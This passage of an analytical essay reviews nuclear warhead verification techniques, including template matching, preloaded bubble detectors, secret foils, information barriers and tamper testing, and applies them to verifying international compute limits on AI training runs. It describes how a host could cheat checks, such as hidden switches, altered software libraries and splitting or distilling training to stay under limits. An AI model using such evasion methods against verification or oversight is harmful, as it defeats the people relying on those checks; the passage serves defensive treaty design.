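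Warhead types that are not deployed on missiles are harder to authenticate. A treaty covering all warheads would include retired designs in storage, and an inspector has much less reason to believe that a stored item is real. Kane and colleagues suggest measuring many items that the host declares to be the same type and deriving a template from their statistics. This would expose a few items that differ from the rest, but it would not expose a warehouse full of identical fakes, which would put the host's own defence at far less risk than fakes on missiles.

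Inspectors also have to keep track of the warhead from the missile to the measuring room, and of the template afterwards. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing the template on a punched card. The host punches the secret counts and some arbitrary padding into the card. The padding stops an inspector from recovering the counts by trial and error. The device displays a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the card, and the inspector writes it down. The inspector then presents the reference warhead. If the warhead matches the card, the card becomes the template, and at later inspections the same fingerprint shows that the host has not changed the card.

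In 100 comparisons using a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, every score was well below the limit of 30 set for 12 energy groups, which a genuine object would exceed about once in 1,000 measurements. This showed that the readings were repeatable, but the template came from the same ball, so the trial did not test whether the method could detect fakes.

Inspectors could first compare objects with each other in pairs and later find an authenticated warhead to use as the reference, as Marleau (2025) notes in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report*. Once one object in the chain matched that reference, the inspectors could have confidence in the rest.

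An AI inspector would have a similar problem with any device calibrated on a training run that the host supplied. A data centre has no obvious equivalent of the deployed missile, which the host itself needs to be real.

### Princeton's preloaded detectors

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested it on simple objects in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

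A beam of neutrons passes through the object and forms an image on a row of detectors behind it, much like an X-ray. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which become visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes contain no electronics, and the bubbles from successive exposures add up. Before the inspection, the host exposes each tube to just enough neutrons to make up for those a genuine warhead will block.

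Suppose 1,200 bubbles would form in each tube with nothing in the beam. The host preloads 700 bubbles in a tube where a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to form 500, and 300 where it would let through enough to form 900. With a genuine warhead in the beam, the inspector counts about 1,200 bubbles in every tube and so learns nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake that added 600 bubbles instead of 500 to the first tube would bring its count to 1,300. Random variation is about 35 bubbles, so the inspector would probably notice.

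The random variation must not reveal the secret either. If the host could preload exactly 700 bubbles, only the other 500 would vary from one measurement to the next, and an inspector with enough measurements could infer that number from the size of the variation. But the host makes the preloads with neutrons, so they vary too, and the total varies by the same amount in every tube.

A host could try to cheat by pairing a fake warhead with a preload made for the fake. To prevent this, the host must supply a preloaded set of detectors for every object, including the reference, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. Suppose the host presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with a matching preload for each. The genuine preload has a one-in-ten chance of going to the reference, in which case everything matches. Otherwise, at least one object gets the wrong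 preload. If the test misses such a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the host's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Two independent rounds would reduce that to less than 4 percent.

Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves an image that reveals something about the objects. An honest mistake in preparing the preloads could do the same.

The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes, seven detectors, and neutrons of one energy from one direction. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result. The test clearly rejected a mirror image of the reference, an arrangement with an extra steel cube, and one with a steel cube missing. The result was less clear for the last fake, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. An identical object would differ that much by chance 1.3 percent of the time, so an inspector who allowed a false-alarm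 rate of only 1 percent would have accepted the fake. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated testing for differences this small.

Vavrek and colleagues point out another weakness of fast neutrons, which pass through different isotopes of an element in much the same way. A host might therefore substitute reactor-grade plutonium for weapons-grade undetected. Measurements at other neutron energies could help reveal the substitution.

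### MIT's secret filters

In 2016, Kemp and colleagues at MIT proposed a method using radiation that does distinguish isotopes. A beam of gamma rays passes through the warhead and then hits a foil. Each isotope in the warhead absorbs gamma rays at characteristic energies. The same isotope in the foil absorbs some of the remaining gamma rays at those energies and re-emits them, so the more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the weaker the uranium-238 signal from the foil. The detectors face the foil, and thick lead shields them from the warhead.

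The host chooses the foil's composition and keeps it secret, so the inspector cannot easily calculate the amount of uranium in the warhead from the signal. The same foil stays in place for both the reference and the candidate, so a change in the signal means the two objects differ.

Vavrek and colleagues tested this on plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic. In the fakes, lead with the same mass per unit area replaced half or all of the uranium. The signal differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations when lead replaced all the uranium, and by 4.6 when it replaced half. A genuine object measured the next day differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed. An alarm limit of 3 standard deviations would have sorted them all correctly. A limit of 5, which the experimenters suggest for treaties that prioritize avoiding false alarms, would have passed the half-lead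 fake.

Real warheads would be much thicker. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need between 15 minutes and five hours to measure one from a single angle, depending on its design.

Even with the foil in place, an inspector might be able to calculate the warhead's thickness, because uranium-238 produces several lines and combining them might give enough equations. To prevent this, the host can also put plates of warhead material in the beam, again of a secret thickness. The inspector could then calculate at most the combined thickness of the warhead and plates, which is only an upper bound on the warhead's.

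An inspector checking a compute limit needs only an upper bound. A host could add a secret number of pointless operations to its training run and let the inspector see the padded total. If the count is complete and the total is below the limit, the run itself must also be below it.

Engel and Danagoulian applied the masking idea to slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. The detector measures each neutron's energy by timing its flight over about 15 metres. A filter of secret composition stays in the beam for both the reference and the candidate. They had no plutonium, so their reference was a cylinder of molybdenum with a tungsten end. They used the same statistic as the three-group example, but with about 1,200 energy groups.

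Measurements of about five minutes were enough to reject cylinders with the wrong proportions of the two metals. A box with the same layers as the cylinder passed when the beam came from the front, because both objects were wider than the beam, but it failed at 45 and 90 degrees. Identical cylinders passed at all three angles. The host has to supply a new filter for each angle, because an inspector could otherwise learn about the object's shape by comparing the measurements.

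Someone could still cheat by swapping one hollow sphere for another with the same wall thickness but a different radius. The two would look identical if inspectors only turned them about their centres, so inspectors would also have to shift the object sideways at random. The method also requires a bare pit, because the explosives that normally surround it would block nearly all the neutrons.

Engel and Danagoulian state that this method is not a zero-knowledge proof, because the inspector records a full spectrum of the pit and filter together. They calculate that if the filter contained 1.8 kilograms of plutonium, the inspector could infer only that the pit's mass was somewhere between zero and more than a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The filter therefore hides the mass, which is the most useful number, but perhaps not every other detail of the pit.

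### What still had to stay hidden

Marleau, of Sandia, argues that the Princeton and MIT methods still contain an information barrier, but in a physical form. The inspector is not allowed to examine the secret foils or watch the host prepare the preloads, which makes it harder to authenticate the rest of the equipment. Even the bubble detectors need some protection after use. Philippe and colleagues assume that the inspector can count the bubbles but cannot measure how radioactive the tubes have become. Their method also relies on a neutron source, instruments to monitor it and a camera system to count the bubbles.

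MIT's methods depend more heavily on electronics. Digital equipment records the whole spectrum, and it is hard to prove that so much data contains nothing secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the secret foil but replaces the digital equipment with a circuit that has about 500 common parts, such as resistors and transistors, and uses no software. After each pulse of neutrons, the voltage on a capacitor rises at a steady rate and serves as a clock. The circuit counts detector signals only while the voltage is within an agreed range, which corresponds to a range of neutron energies, and shows the count on a row of lights.

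The inspector receives two counts, one at an energy where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one at an energy where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has an absorption line. In a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, their ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The result comes from two days when the neutron generator was stable. At another time, the count rates for identical set-ups varied by more than 15 percent within a day.

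The raw detector signals, which could reveal the full spectrum, reach only 15 of the parts. Both sides would have to check those parts with particular care, along with the detector, cables and power supply. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape, and they leave the rules for certification to later work.

Sandia's alternative, CONFIDANTE, does not require the host to put any secret into the instrument. Two warheads stand on opposite sides of one detector, and a patterned shield rotates around the detector. One half of the pattern is the inverse of the other, so whatever the shield blocks from one warhead, it lets through from the other. If the warheads are identical, the count rate stays constant as the shield turns. In August 2025, Marleau's team took CONFIDANTE and a gamma-ray version, COGNIZANT, to Pantex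 and measured two warhead-like assemblies that contained no explosives or electrical components. Marleau reports that the data showed a match between identical items and a mismatch between different ones.

Small fluctuations occur as the edges of the pattern pass the detector, and Marleau warns that they could reveal design information if someone saved the data from many measurements. In the proposed inspection procedure, the inspectors see only whether an alarm has gone off because a count was too high or too low. This is a very simple information barrier, but the inspectors still have to confirm that the counter works.

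## Getting both sides to trust the measuring device

With an information barrier, the inspector doesn't have to look inside the warhead, but both sides have to trust the instrument. Kowitt and colleagues describe this as shifting the challenge from the warhead to the barrier.

The host fears a hidden transmitter, which could work without a radio. For example, if the green light took slightly longer to come on for heavier objects, an inspector with a stopwatch could estimate the mass. A malfunction could also leak readings by accident. The inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. The host could trigger it with a radio signal, a date or a particular radioactive source left near the detector. Either feature might take only a few lines of code, or a few transistors among millions.

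Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that for a barrier to succeed, the host must be willing to let it measure classified items and the inspector must have high confidence in the result. They conclude that no system had met both conditions in thirty years of research. The Los Alamos device of 2000 measured a real pit, but American laboratories built it and ran it on their own site.

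### From specification to final check

No treaty has adopted a full procedure for checking a device that handles secret readings, but proposals and exercises have supplied most of the steps.

The two sides begin by jointly specifying what the device measures, what answers it may display and how each side may check it. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, gives a reason for doing this together. Norwegian reviewers of British research warned that states without nuclear weapons might distrust a barrier they had not helped to develop, even if it was fit for purpose. The reviewers preferred simple, familiar technology and thought inspectors should be free to reverse-engineer it.

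Both sides then receive the complete design, including circuit diagrams, parts lists and source code. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists recent advice on making the code easier to check, such as writing in C rather than the more complicated C++ and using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Both sides can look for faults in an open design, but they still need to know whether the physical device matches it.

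Both sides need several identical copies of the device so they can take some apart. They can also buy ordinary commercial parts without telling the seller what they are for, which makes it harder for anyone to plant altered ones. Yan and Glaser report that American engineers combined such "blind buying" with random selection when they built an attribute system between 2005 and 2008.

The two sides should choose at random which copies of the device to use and which to take apart. Kowitt and colleagues recommend a scheme from Engel and Danagoulian, in which the inspector supplies *n* copies, the host destroys all but two in testing them, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at no more than 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies, which is the chance that two altered copies both survive. But a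 single altered copy might be enough if it contained a hidden transmitter. Its chance of surviving is 2/*n*, or 20 percent for ten copies, and the inspector would have to supply 100 copies to reduce that to 2 percent.

The inspector can use the same method against the host. Suppose the host has held ten copies, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine back to its laboratory. If the host altered one copy, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the inspector picked it for the measurement. If the host altered two or more, at least one would be among the nine. Both calculations assume that whoever takes a copy apart can recognise an alteration.

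The inspector's equipment is most vulnerable to tampering while the host is certifying it. Vavrek and colleagues describe New START's rules, which covered only simple neutron counters. Inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between uses. For a device that measures warheads, the host would probably want more time and might want to work alone. The inspector should therefore choose which copy of the device to use only after the host has finished examining all of them, because who last had a device alone matters more than who built it.

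Once a copy has been chosen, random selection offers no further protection, because the host knows which copy to alter. Both sides have to watch that copy and seal its enclosure. One type of seal contains glitter in a clear adhesive. The inspector photographs the glitter's random pattern and later compares it with a new photograph, since anyone who replaced the seal would have to reproduce the pattern. But Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with a state's resources could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. Seals are therefore more useful over short periods, such as an afternoon, than over a year.

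Just before the measurement, the inspector checks the device with a known source. Under New START, inspectors confirmed that the neutron counters responded to a calibration source but did little or no testing of the counters' software for tampering. This check exposes a broken detector but not a well-designed hidden switch that stays off until the warhead arrives. Inspectors could make cheating harder by putting known objects in the same type of container as the warheads and mixing them in, so that neither the host's operators nor the device could distinguish a test from a real measurement.

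### The copy that measured the secret

After the measurement, the inspector would like to take home the device that produced the result. The host has good reason to refuse, because the device's processor and memory have held the secret readings. The host would have to be certain that no trace of them remained, including anywhere a hidden feature might have copied them.

Britain and Norway jointly developed a barrier that partly avoided this conflict by using separate modules. According to Cliff and colleagues, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before a measurement and then check the one it had removed. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is where a hidden switch would be most useful.

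The inspector has to examine the unused copies in place of the used one. If the inspector chose the used copy at random and finds nothing wrong with the others, it was probably sound when chosen, and joint custody has to protect it in the hours after that. A device that had monitored a training run for months would be harder to release and guard, because it would have handled much more secret data and spent much longer in the host's building.

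### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain had been studying how to verify warhead dismantlement since 1998, and in 2005 it offered to work with a state that had no nuclear weapons. Norway accepted, and the two countries began joint research in 2007. The British participants were the Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. The Norwegian participants were the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority and the seismic research institute NORSAR. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, was the independent observer, and Cliff and colleagues wrote its report.

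The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to seek such help, so a leak of design information could have put both in breach. In *Semiannual Technical Summary*, Mykkeltveit (2012) describes how they avoided this risk by inventing a weapon and swapping roles. The Norwegians played hosts from Torland, a nuclear-armed kingdom that had promised to dismantle its ten remaining Odin bombs. The British played inspectors from the Republic of Luvania. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a common gamma-ray source, instead of plutonium.

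AWE built one prototype barrier and two of the Norwegian institutes built another, both from a joint design. The device checked whether the gamma-ray energies matched the declared material, and deleted the readings as soon as it had shown a green or red light. It ran on batteries and used mostly off-the-shelf parts. It tested only whether the material was present. It could not test the mass because, as Mykkeltveit points out, a device cannot apply a mass limit unless the host has declared something about the mass.

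In December 2008 the inspectors toured a mock weapons laboratory in Norway and negotiated over access. They asked to use the barrier on the bomb outside its container, and Torland refused, suspecting a ploy. The inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape.

The inspectors returned in June 2009 and followed one bomb through several days of dismantlement. Torland supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The two sides used the barrier four times, and each time it confirmed the declared material. Other measures worked less well. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

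At the end, the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had leaked. The partners were more cautious. Nothing they had used could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place, and they thought detecting plutonium would not be enough to show that a host had not cheated. They also wanted a way to measure confidence, which the players could only describe in words. Hosts and inspectors became friendlier during the week, and the partners thought this could help build trust, provided the inspectors kept their professional detachment.

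The exercise provides little evidence about the barrier's resistance to cheating. Both sides pretended that they had authenticated and certified the equipment beforehand, which Cliff and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of actually doing so. They add that nobody practised any evasion. In Field Test 34, the organisers did cheat, and the inspectors rarely noticed.

In 2010 the partners held a less friendly exercise at an AWE site in Britain, with Norwegians as the inspectors. The planners told the British hosts to put security first. The hosts limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, much of which went on changing into protective clothing. They again insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment. The Norwegians replied that both sides had to be able to trust the equipment, and the two teams agreed on random sampling for the seals, a simpler version of the procedure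 for choosing between copies of a barrier. The inspectors could take away a sample of the host's seals for testing and check the others once the host had applied them.

A later prototype was designed to determine the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Kütt and Glaser note that the partners published its software and circuit diagrams. During the project, the UK government wrote that both parties would need "full trust and confidence" in how a barrier worked. The partners came to believe that a verification system would be widely accepted only if states without nuclear weapons were involved. They made progress on that by designing the device together, but left most of the technical work of authentication for later.

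### Princeton's old processors

Most designers of information barriers have said they wanted a simple device, but Kütt and Glaser compare the hardware of several systems and find that few designers built one.

| Device | Main processor | Operating software |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos attribute system (2000) | Intel 386 and 486 | DOS and Windows |
| Its successor (2005–2008) | PC processor, with a simple 8-bit chip for the barrier | Windows XP and custom code |
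| UK–Norway, later prototype | 8-bit microcontroller, 16 MHz | Custom code |
| Princeton IBX (2015) | 32-bit ARM processor, 866 MHz | Linux |
| Princeton IBX II (2019) | 8-bit MOS 6502, 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in software |

Princeton's first device, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), had few parts and ran open-source software on a commercial circuit board. But the processor and the board's circuit were proprietary, so an inspector could read the program but not the full hardware design.

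For IBX II, the team used an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. The barrier's program is about 4,000 bytes, roughly two typed pages, which leaves little room to hide anything.

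Kütt and Glaser also argue that when manufacturers designed the chip in the 1970s, nobody could have planted a back door to defeat a warhead inspection, because the inspection's hardware and software did not yet exist.

IBX II compares an object with a template using 12 energy groups, much as TRIS does with 17. The team made a template from cobalt-60 sources, then measured the same sources 150 times alone and 150 times with a weak caesium-137 source added. The two sets of scores were clearly separate. At the count rates expected in a real inspection, each measurement would take two or three minutes.

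The argument from age works only if the chip is actually old. A company still makes the 6502, and a state could put modern circuitry in a package with a 1982 label. The team planned to compare X-ray images of the chip with the known circuit, or to confirm the age of the parts directly. IBX II also has two purpose-built cards, one of which contains a commercial high-voltage module that the team says it could replace with separate parts. Kowitt and colleagues object that even an old computer runs stored software, which the two sides must authenticate. Their own circuit of about 500 parts has no software, but this means they have to change the hardware to measure something else.

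### Testing with random inputs

Vavrek and colleagues test whether the whole device still behaves as it did before the host had it, rather than inspecting every part. They adapt fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to a program to expose faults. The inspector runs the device through a secret random sequence of settings, such as detector voltages and measurement times, and records the results. The host then takes the device for certification. When it comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the two sets of results.

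The test allows for the randomness of radioactive decay by using nearly the same statistic as the three-group example of template matching, averaged over 1,024 energy channels. A score much higher than 1 suggests tampering.

In one attack they tried, the host knows when the inspection will take place and adds code that duplicates a random 10 percent of the gamma-ray signals during that period. The host presents a warhead with 10 percent of its fissile material missing, and the extra signals roughly make up the difference. After doing this with ten warheads, the host would have kept about one warhead's worth of material. The code replaces functions in a common software library that the measuring program uses, so the program itself does not change and checking its cryptographic fingerprint would not reveal the attack.

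In trials with a sodium iodide detector and a small caesium source, fuzz testing detected both types of tampering that the team tried. The inspector can also vary the device's clock, so the test can look for a switch that responds to the date. It would miss a switch that responds to something the inspector never varies, such as an unusual source that the host places beside the warhead.

In the team's basic procedure, the inspector runs the second sequence after the host returns the device, but a host might not return a device that had measured a warhead. The inspector could instead run the sequence before the measurement, which Vavrek and colleagues also suggest as a guard against malicious code that deletes itself after the inspection. This would work only if the host had no chance to tamper with the device between the sequence and the measurement.

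### Sandia's barrier on commercial hardware

Sandia has tried to reduce what the host has to hide, so that a barrier can run on commercial equipment. *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* (Padilla, 2020) describes a device that never builds up a spectrum. It scores each gamma ray as it arrives, giving +1 if the energy is typical of the material in question, −1 if it suggests something else, and 0 if it is uninformative. The device keeps only the running total, which indicates how likely the material is to be present.

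In the standard test, the device was right 90 percent of the time about whether a sample contained barium-133, an unclassified test material. But only about 12 percent of the samples contained barium, so a device that always reported no barium would have been right about 88 percent of the time. In further tests at various count rates, accuracy fell to between 62 and 65 percent, and the device wrongly reported barium in more than a third of the samples without it. Padilla was still adjusting the scores to reduce these errors.

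In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues describe a machine-learning system that uses data from common gamma detectors to identify weapons-grade material with more than 90 percent accuracy. They aim to shorten development by avoiding custom detectors and processors. For a treaty, the rates at which the system rejects genuine warheads and accepts fakes matter more than its overall accuracy.

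Keeping only a running total helps the host because the device holds less that could leak. It helps the inspector less, because a commercial computer has far more places to hide a switch than an Apple IIe. Machine learning can make the inspector's problem worse if the scoring rules come from training rather than from physics that both sides can work out on paper.

### Whether anyone can prove a device is clean

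Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed. The post quotes a claim that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system", but attributes it only to "one review". Yan and Glaser's review is an obvious candidate, but their conference paper does not contain the sentence. It makes the milder claim that hidden trapdoors and leaks are "serious obstacles" to adopting information barriers. Because the quotation has no named author, the claim needs support from other evidence.

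Modern chips are hard to check for tampering. Kowitt and colleagues note that information barriers are likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture. In that survey, Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker can, for instance, change the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without adding a component or altering the layout. Cankaya and colleagues say this change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

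Some researchers have responded by avoiding trusted electronics where they can. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes secret foils that protect the host's information without electronics or software. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) proposes passive sensors whose material itself makes the data trustworthy.

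Kütt and Glaser, and Kowitt and colleagues, think that electronics can work if they are simple enough. They have a good case, because a treaty can work without proof that a device has no vulnerabilities, as long as cheating is likely enough to fail, and the consequences of failure are serious enough, that a state would not try. Random selection can provide that, but only if the device is simple enough for the people who take copies apart to recognise an altered one. If they cannot detect changed dopants in a chip, a cheat can alter all 100 copies, and destroying 98 of them will reveal nothing.

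So the verdict seems right about modern digital chips but too sweeping for a board of 500 ordinary parts. The 6502 is somewhere in between. Even for the simplest devices, though, most of the evidence shows only that they measure correctly. Kütt and Glaser left the physical checking of their chip to future work. Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could tamper with an analogue part too, and they left the rules for certification to future work. In a fair test, one team would hide a switch in some copies of the device and another team would try to find it.

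*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends much the same approach for data-centre monitoring devices, which might also hide features for spying or sabotage. All parties would use the same design, which would be open-source, mutually vetted and as simple as possible, and they might develop it together. The paper acknowledges that full scanning and disclosure would be harder for the chips that analyse the data.

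The speed required is the main obstacle to making such devices simple. IBX II can record at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a device monitoring a single 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre must handle millions of packets a second, which requires chips that nobody can fully inspect. They propose that each side bring its own chips and check the other's over split optical fibres.

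## Deciding what the device should certify about a training run

Before engineers can build a device for a data centre, negotiators have to decide what its green light will mean. As with warheads, the device could check for an agreed property, called an attribute, or compare the run with a reference, called a template. One possible attribute is that the run used fewer operations than the treaty's limit. A template could be a recording of the pattern of power use or chip-to-chip traffic from a workload that both sides accept as permitted. The device would then check whether recordings of later runs matched it.

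### A total or a matching pattern

The attribute suits a compute limit much better than it suits a warhead. Warhead limits had to be loose to protect the host's secrets, but the limit on a training run is public, so the device can test against it directly. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ complies, and the inspector doesn't need to know how close it came.

Matching a run to a template would reveal little about the run's size, because training repeats the same few steps, and an hour of a week-long run looks much like an hour of a year-long one. The template would also go out of date whenever the host changed its model, its code or the number of chips, and inspectors would have to check again that the new one was genuine.

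Templates could still help the device recognise work other than training, such as inference (running finished models), which will probably take up much of a military data centre's time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting, in which the host declares what its chips did, the inspector checks the declarations, and the host shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a hall has 5,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days they provide 3.6 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2.8 million at full speed. If the device could recognise 830,000 chip-hours as inference, too few would remain for such a run.

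Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work well against a state trying to cheat. They expect that classifying work from outside measurements, such as power use, would be difficult. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples, but a host with a classified run is unlikely to agree to that.

They think restricting the cables is more promising. During training, chips exchange large numbers of corrections to the model's parameters, while a finished model only takes in and sends out text. The two sides could divide a hall into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The hall could then run a finished model efficiently but could not efficiently train a large one. The inspector would have to check the cables instead of identifying what kind of work the chips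 were doing.

### Proposed limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them specify limits: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023).

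| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licensing or monitoring above | Ban on computing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOPS |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOPS |

The strictest ban sets a limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same computation. Their limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for putting a plain number in a treaty.

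The speed limits may be easier to check than the totals. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOPS allows 10,000 chips, which would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. An inspector who had confirmed the speed limit would hardly need to measure the total. Aguirre's limit allows 100,000 chips, which could reach the same total in 116 days, so the inspector would have to check both speed and total.

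An information barrier could be especially useful for runs that are large enough to need monitoring but still legal. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a state that wanted to carry out a run above 10²² FLOP would first have to give an international body supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. The draft restricts copying and disclosure to protect classified data, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read surveillance reports on those terms. It might accept a device that certified only that the run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. However, the draft also limits such runs to a list of approved techniques, and inspectors could not check this from a compute total.

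### What counts as one run

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A host trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, saves it, and later trains it further in two sessions of 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No session exceeds the limit, but the three together use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, from pre-training on large datasets to later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not specify whether further training of the same model counts as a new run that starts from zero.

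The European Union has faced similar questions because its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this threshold applies to the cumulative amount of computation behind a model. If a company merges two models, the total includes the training of both.

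A treaty should probably do the same, but it should not borrow the Commission's rule about who is responsible for a modified model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is reasonable for sparing small businesses paperwork, but if a treaty ignored modifications below it, a host could nearly double a model's total training compute in three steps.

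The device could keep a cumulative total by using commitments, like the fingerprint of the punched card in the Princeton warhead scheme. At the end of each session, it would store a fingerprint of the model's parameters with the total so far. When the host loaded the model again, the device would find the matching fingerprint and continue counting from that total. A host could make an old model look new by changing one parameter, so the device would have to reject any model without a record unless the model's initial parameters were random numbers generated by an agreed method.

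Under the Pentagon's plan, the data centre would start with a company's finished model, which may already have exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are freely available, so a treaty could not stop people from using them. The draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand chips at full speed would reach in 28 hours. The device might therefore have to apply this much lower limit to the Pentagon's planned training, and a violation could be over in a couple of days.

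A host could also divide the work among several organisations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats formal partners as a single developer. It suggests that regulators might also count any component the developer itself released openly in the previous six months or so. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave the first half of the training out of the total. Under a treaty, the state would have to be responsible for its contractors too.

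Negotiators could avoid defining a run by having the device certify that the chips in a building performed no more than T operations of any kind between two dates. But inference would count toward the same limit, so a busy data centre could exceed it without training anything. A host could also split a run across periods or buildings, and no single certificate would show the total.

### Which operations count

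The amount of compute attributed to a training run can depend heavily on how a treaty treats data written by other models. The Commission gives a common approximation for the training compute of a language model, which is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a host trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all written by a larger model with 400 billion parameters. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating its training data took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens had taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

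| What the treaty counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Training the new model | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also generating its data | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also training the larger model | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model complies only under the narrowest definition. The Commission would arrive at the middle figure if the generated data was private. The Commission also counts samples the developer discarded, so a company that generates 100 and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. It excludes publicly accessible generated data and the compute used to train the larger model.

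Casper and colleagues would also include the larger model's training, unless that model was an existing open one. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so they call this omission the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was produced partly by distilling DeepSeek's R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 does not include training R1. They say an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines did count such "teacher" models.

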